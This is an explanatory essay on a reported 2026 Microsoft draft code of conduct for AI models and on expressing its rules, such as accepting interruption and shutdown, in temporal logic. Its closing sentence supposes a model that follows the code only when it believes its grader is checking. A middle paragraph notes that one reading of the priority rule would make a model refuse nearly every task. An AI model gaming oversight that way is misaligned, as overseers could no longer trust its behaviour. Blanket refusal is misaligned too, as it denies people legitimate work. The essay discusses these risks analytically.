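In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks priorities in ordinary prose. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code comes first, then the policies of the company that operates the model, then the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can override a set of absolute constraints or the rules on human control, which require a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. Within these fixed rules, a model should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the downside of refusing a legitimate request.

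Logic can make some of these rules more exact. For example, one formal version of the rule about interruption is G(stop → XG ¬act), which means that the agent never acts again after a stop signal. (A usable version would let someone restart it.) If the signal arrives halfway through a file transfer, a helpful model might otherwise undo the half it has finished, but the formula forbids this because undoing is an action. One of Microsoft's test scenarios, described in InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), similarly checks that a model stops a transfer without reversing completed steps on its own initiative. With the formula, a program could check every log for violations, including logs of situations that no test scenario covers.

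A formal version would also have to state how strong the priority is. "Human control comes first" could mean that the model must never break the rule on any possible run, that it must make a violation as unlikely as possible, or that it must keep the risk of a violation below a set limit. Under the second reading, taken literally, the model would refuse nearly every task, like the robot in its cupboard. Given a model of the environment, an algorithm could compute which rules conflict and how much following each one reduces compliance with the others. That would be useful because InfoCom reports that Microsoft plans to evaluate 15 behaviours and accepts that many of them may conflict.

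Other rules gain little from being translated into temporal logic. For example, models must stay within their authorised scope, and human auditors must be able to understand what they do. A formula would turn the hard words, "authorised" and "understand", into propositions, and somebody would still have to build a detector for each. Microsoft seems aware of the difficulty. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company is asking the public where the language is too loose to evaluate. Loose language also has an advantage, because a language model can try to apply a sentence to a case that its writers never imagined, whereas an automaton can respond only to labels that someone defined beforehand.

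Microsoft hasn't trained any model on its draft code of conduct, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. It calls the code a "north star" and concedes that written objectives alone can't ensure alignment, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. Rewriting the code in temporal logic wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that had learned to please its grader could still follow the code only when it believed the grader was checking.
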